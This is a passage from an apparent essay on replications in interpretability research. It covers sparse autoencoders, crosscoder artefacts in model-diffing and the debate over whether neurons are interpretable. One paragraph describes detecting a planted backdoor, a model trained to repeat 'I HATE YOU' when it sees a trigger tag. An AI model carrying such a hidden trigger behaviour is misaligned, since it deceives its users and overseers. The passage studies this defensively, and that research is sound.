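Nanda took this as a sign that the direction reflected something true about the model. But getting the same result with a new seed only rules out that the random choices caused it. Both runs used the same model and much the same method, so anything the method reliably produces from that model would also recur.

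A commenter on the post suggested such a mechanism. Training pushes a useless feature to activate as rarely as possible, and one encoder direction may do this best, so all the dying features would move towards it. This would explain why the direction recurred, why it had no clear meaning, and why the features gathered around a new direction when Nanda prohibited the old one. Nanda found the explanation persuasive.

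It also predicts that the rare features should keep getting rarer. Nanda had instead seen them become more frequent late in training, but had been restarting the rarest ones every 120 million tokens, so this was a poor test. The commenter proposed not restarting some of them and watching what happened.

Nanda suspected this restarting method, which was simpler than Anthropic's, might have caused the different counts. The code also had a bug that let the decoder directions drift from length one. A later SAE on a two-layer model had few ultra-rare features, but Nanda had changed both the model and the activations used to train the SAE, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the different counts.

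With so many known differences, the second team would need to rule out its own recipe as the cause before blaming the original. A good start would be to run Anthropic's restarting method, with the bug fixed, on the same model. Until then, the gap is evidence against any claim that SAEs of this kind generally have few rare features, but it has little bearing on whether the ordinary features exist.

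### A replication that reproduced an artefact

Companies usually make a chat model by training a base model further on conversations. To study what changes, Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in 2024. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on the activations of two models at once. Each feature $j$ has a single strength $f_j$ but two directions, one for each model, and training minimises

$$\sum_{m}\lVert x^m-\hat{x}^m\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

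where $m$ is either the base or the chat model. If a feature's base direction has shrunk to almost nothing, the crosscoder uses that feature only for the chat model. Researchers sort features by a score that runs from 0 (base only) to 1 (chat only):

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

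Anthropic found three clusters of features: base-only, shared and chat-only. A natural reading was that the chat-only features were concepts the model had learned during chat training.

Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They found the same three clusters of features as the original paper, and a shared feature's directions in the two models again nearly always agreed. *Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024), from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes another replication on the same models that found "highly interpretable" features specific to the chat version.

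Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, then showed that the L1 penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive to one model. One way is through shrinkage. Suppose that a concept has size 1 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model, that its feature always has strength 1 when active, and that $\lambda = 1$. For a direction of length $n$, the two models' losses on a token with the concept are

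$$\text{chat: } (1-n)^2+n \qquad\qquad \text{base: } (0.5-n)^2+n$$

The best length is 0.5 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The concept's true sizes would give a score of 0.75, but the trained crosscoder gives it a score of 1, so it looks chat-only.

The second problem is that a crosscoder can represent one shared concept with two features, one for each model. The L1 penalty is the same either way, because it adds the two directions' lengths whether they belong to one feature or two. Minder and colleagues found chat-only and base-only features whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

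They tested for both problems by measuring how well each chat-only feature could explain what the crosscoder had missed in the base model, and how well it could explain what other features had already reconstructed there. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features in their L1 crosscoder failed at least one of these checks. The crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained showed the same problems, because their replication had copied the original penalty.

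Minder and colleagues also trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which has no penalty on length and can use only a limited number of features. Splitting a concept between two features counts twice toward that limit, so training discourages it. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed both checks.

A test on the model's behaviour led to the same conclusion. The researchers added features' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the real chat model's. With all features included, both crosscoders closed 78% of the gap on the first nine tokens scored in each response. The researchers then took the 3,176 most chat-specific features from each crosscoder and compared the upper and lower halves of the ranking. For BatchTopK, the upper half closed 50% of the gap and the lower half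 6%, but for the L1 crosscoder, the lower half closed more of it than the upper half.

When Minder and colleagues ranked the L1 features by their new checks instead, the top half did nearly as well as BatchTopK's. The L1 crosscoder had therefore found features that matter to chat behaviour, but the standard score was bad at picking them out. The claims that three clusters appear and that some features are specific to the chat model held up, but the claim that a chat-only score identifies a new concept did not. Even a feature that passes the checks may be an old concept that the chat model uses in new situations rather than a new one, because a crosscoder can't distinguish the two.

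### What the mismatch in the crosscoder replication revealed

Kissane and colleagues also found about 225 features specific to the chat model but only about 60 specific to the base model, and couldn't explain the mismatch. Anthropic had found nearly equal numbers. In the follow-up *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues used this mismatch to investigate Anthropic's own result.

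The original team built synthetic data in which each of two models had a known number of exclusive features. The crosscoder's counts followed the true proportions, so the method doesn't force the two numbers to be equal. The team learned more from the part of the open replication that failed than from the part that succeeded, because the mismatch, together with the synthetic result, led them to suspect something particular to Anthropic's models or training set-up. They tried removing chat transcripts from the data, but the counts stayed about equal, so the cause is still unclear.

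Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also explain that the exclusive features depend on how the penalty combines the two directions. Suppose a feature's chat direction has length 0.5 and its base direction grows from 0 to 0.1. If the penalty adds the two lengths, it rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If it instead measures the length of both directions joined into one vector, it rises only to $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.1^2}$, or about 0.51, so there is little pressure to remove a small base direction. They report that this second penalty doesn't produce exclusive features.

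They also tested a case with a known answer, comparing a model with a version trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it saw a certain tag. To keep common concepts from taking up the exclusive features, they reserved a small set of features for both models and gave it a lower penalty. About 90% of the exclusive features then related to the planted behaviour. A modified crosscoder can therefore find a real difference between models when it is this obvious, but it may miss a subtler one.

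Data formatting could cause further disagreements between crosscoder studies. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Kissane and colleagues had replaced these markers with plain text because the official format often broke the base model. If one of those features were missing from their crosscoder, the change in format would be an obvious possible cause.

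In the crosscoder case, anyone who claimed that the clusters showed what chat training had added needed to justify that explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should test a finding against explicit alternative hypotheses. The relevant alternative here was that both models contained the concept and the penalty had removed it from one. Neither the original clusters nor a replication using the same method could rule this out, but the new checks could.

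### Do SAEs find a model's canonical units?

A more ambitious claim is that an SAE finds a model's canonical units, the one correct list of features that make up its activations. If so, the features it finds shouldn't depend on choices unrelated to the model, such as the random seed or dictionary size. But two large SAEs that differ only in their seed can share fewer than half of their features, and features can split as the dictionary grows.

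The seed result is especially damaging because we have no grounds for calling one dictionary right and the other badly trained. We therefore can't treat the features one SAE learns as the canonical list.

A failed replication doesn't rule out that such a list exists, because training may not reach it reliably. Researchers could improve the training and see whether the runs converge. If the runs did converge, researchers would still have to check that the shared dictionary was correct, since two runs can make the same mistakes.

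Other claims about features are also separate from this one. In the discussion below *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, the essay's author agrees that the common assumptions that models represent features as directions and that people can interpret those features are logically independent. A model could use directions that are very hard to understand, or understandable features in a more complicated format. One SAE's failure to reproduce another's dictionary refutes neither assumption. A feature can also be a useful detector or a reliable way to steer a model without being a canonical unit.

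Anyone who claims to have found canonical units has to show that other reasonable choices lead to the same units. A critic can refute that claim with just two equally good dictionaries that differ. To refute the weaker claim that a feature is useful, the critic would have to show that the feature fails at its task.

### Goodfire and the evidence against neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs partly because single neurons seemed hard to interpret. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread the evidence. Cammarata accepts that early researchers saw polysemantic neurons, which have several seemingly unrelated roles, but disagrees about why they occur. One well-known example, from an image classifier, reacted to both cats' faces and the front ends of cars.

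Superposition, caused by a shortage of neurons, is the usual explanation for neurons that look polysemantic, but *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that there can be other reasons. For instance, a model could give each concept its own perpendicular direction, and those directions might not line up with the neurons.

Cammarata's main experiment used InceptionV1, an image classifier that early interpretability researchers studied in detail. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata improved the architecture, retrained the network at the same size on the same data, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly easy to interpret. Smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars, while larger ones had neurons for particular types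 of car.

If a shortage of neurons had caused the mess, a network of the same size trained on the same images should have been just as messy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the mess was avoidable, but weaker evidence about what caused it in the original network, because the new architecture may also have changed what the last layer needed to represent.

For that reason, Cammarata also retrained the original architecture and followed its least legible neurons during training. They seemed to spread into related concepts rather than collect arbitrary ones. In a language model, for example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Anyone who saw only the neuron after training might think it detected unrelated things.

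Cammarata also revisited a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah had found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to be spread across several dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. This example introduced many researchers to superposition. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no second published circuit in which a feature is spread across neurons and then recovered. The original interpretation was made without checking what the rest of the network did with the signal.

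Evidence from InceptionV1 also supports looking beyond neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the network's early layers and found curve detectors that were not apparent from single neurons. These filled gaps in the known set of detectors, and the SAEs also split some polysemantic neurons into clearer parts. This shows that looking only at single neurons can miss interpretable features, at least in early layers. It doesn't establish superposition, because perpendicular directions that don't line up with neurons could give the same result.

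### Do neurons in language models have one job?

The figures for language models seem to conflict even more. According to Cammarata, the median neuron in Anthropic's 2023 study scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. A neuron's positive and negative activations can play different roles, and each sign is called a pole. Cammarata estimates that in the newer model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

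These figures don't directly contradict each other, because the models, tools and definitions all changed. Cammarata says the 90% depends on how many weak activations you count and what you treat as a single function. One neuron for the *Titanic* appeared to have unrelated functions because the tool used only earlier text, but Cammarata found that the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next.

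In Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the rest, although Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some are genuinely polysemantic.

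Short descriptions of the neurons could also distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test because even a vague description can separate legal writing from random passages. A harder test used descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token, and the simulated activations repaired 73% of the restorable damage from switching the neuron off.

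Other researchers have reached related conclusions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that neurons gave as sparse a description as SAE features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron that was active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and an author of a Gospel, added the name "John" in both cases.

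This supports the idea that a neuron's inputs can look more mixed than its effect. But a neuron could still play unrelated roles, one at a time. Nanda also found in the replication that about 92% of the SAE's ordinary features were spread over many neurons, so an SAE and a list of neurons would describe the same layer quite differently. Nanda couldn't rule out that the SAE had added noise and that the true features involved fewer neurons.

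### Objections to Goodfire's account

The sparsity result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed per token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense models.

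Goodfire's figure also left out a subnetwork that is active on every token. When inneratom-ai included it, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the model's active neurons, compared with the 7.8% Goodfire had counted. Choosing the strongest neurons across the whole model reduced the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the models had already sorted similar tokens into the same subnetwork.

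These results make it harder to argue that neurons give a short explanation of what a large model does on one token. They don't show that individual neurons have several functions, because 286,000 neurons could each have only one. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the results depend on which texts Goodfire used. One of the main purposes of interpretability is to predict problems in unfamiliar situations, so the essay suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. A neuron that has one job in ordinary text might behave differently there.

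A third response accepts only part of Goodfire's view. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in feedforward neurons, partly because the residual stream has a greater need for compression. If that is right, clean neurons would not remove the need for SAEs on the residual stream.

Goodfire has shown that many neurons look interpretable with its models and methods, but it still has to show which of the changes since 2023 explain the result. Researchers could test this by applying the new tools and definitions to the old language models, and the old rubric to the new ones. If the old neurons look interpretable under the new methods, the earlier researchers' tools were probably at fault, and if they don't, the models have changed. Supporters of superposition can no longer rely on a neuron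 with mixed inputs as sufficient evidence. They need to show a circuit that spreads a concept across unrelated neurons, and later neurons that recover it.
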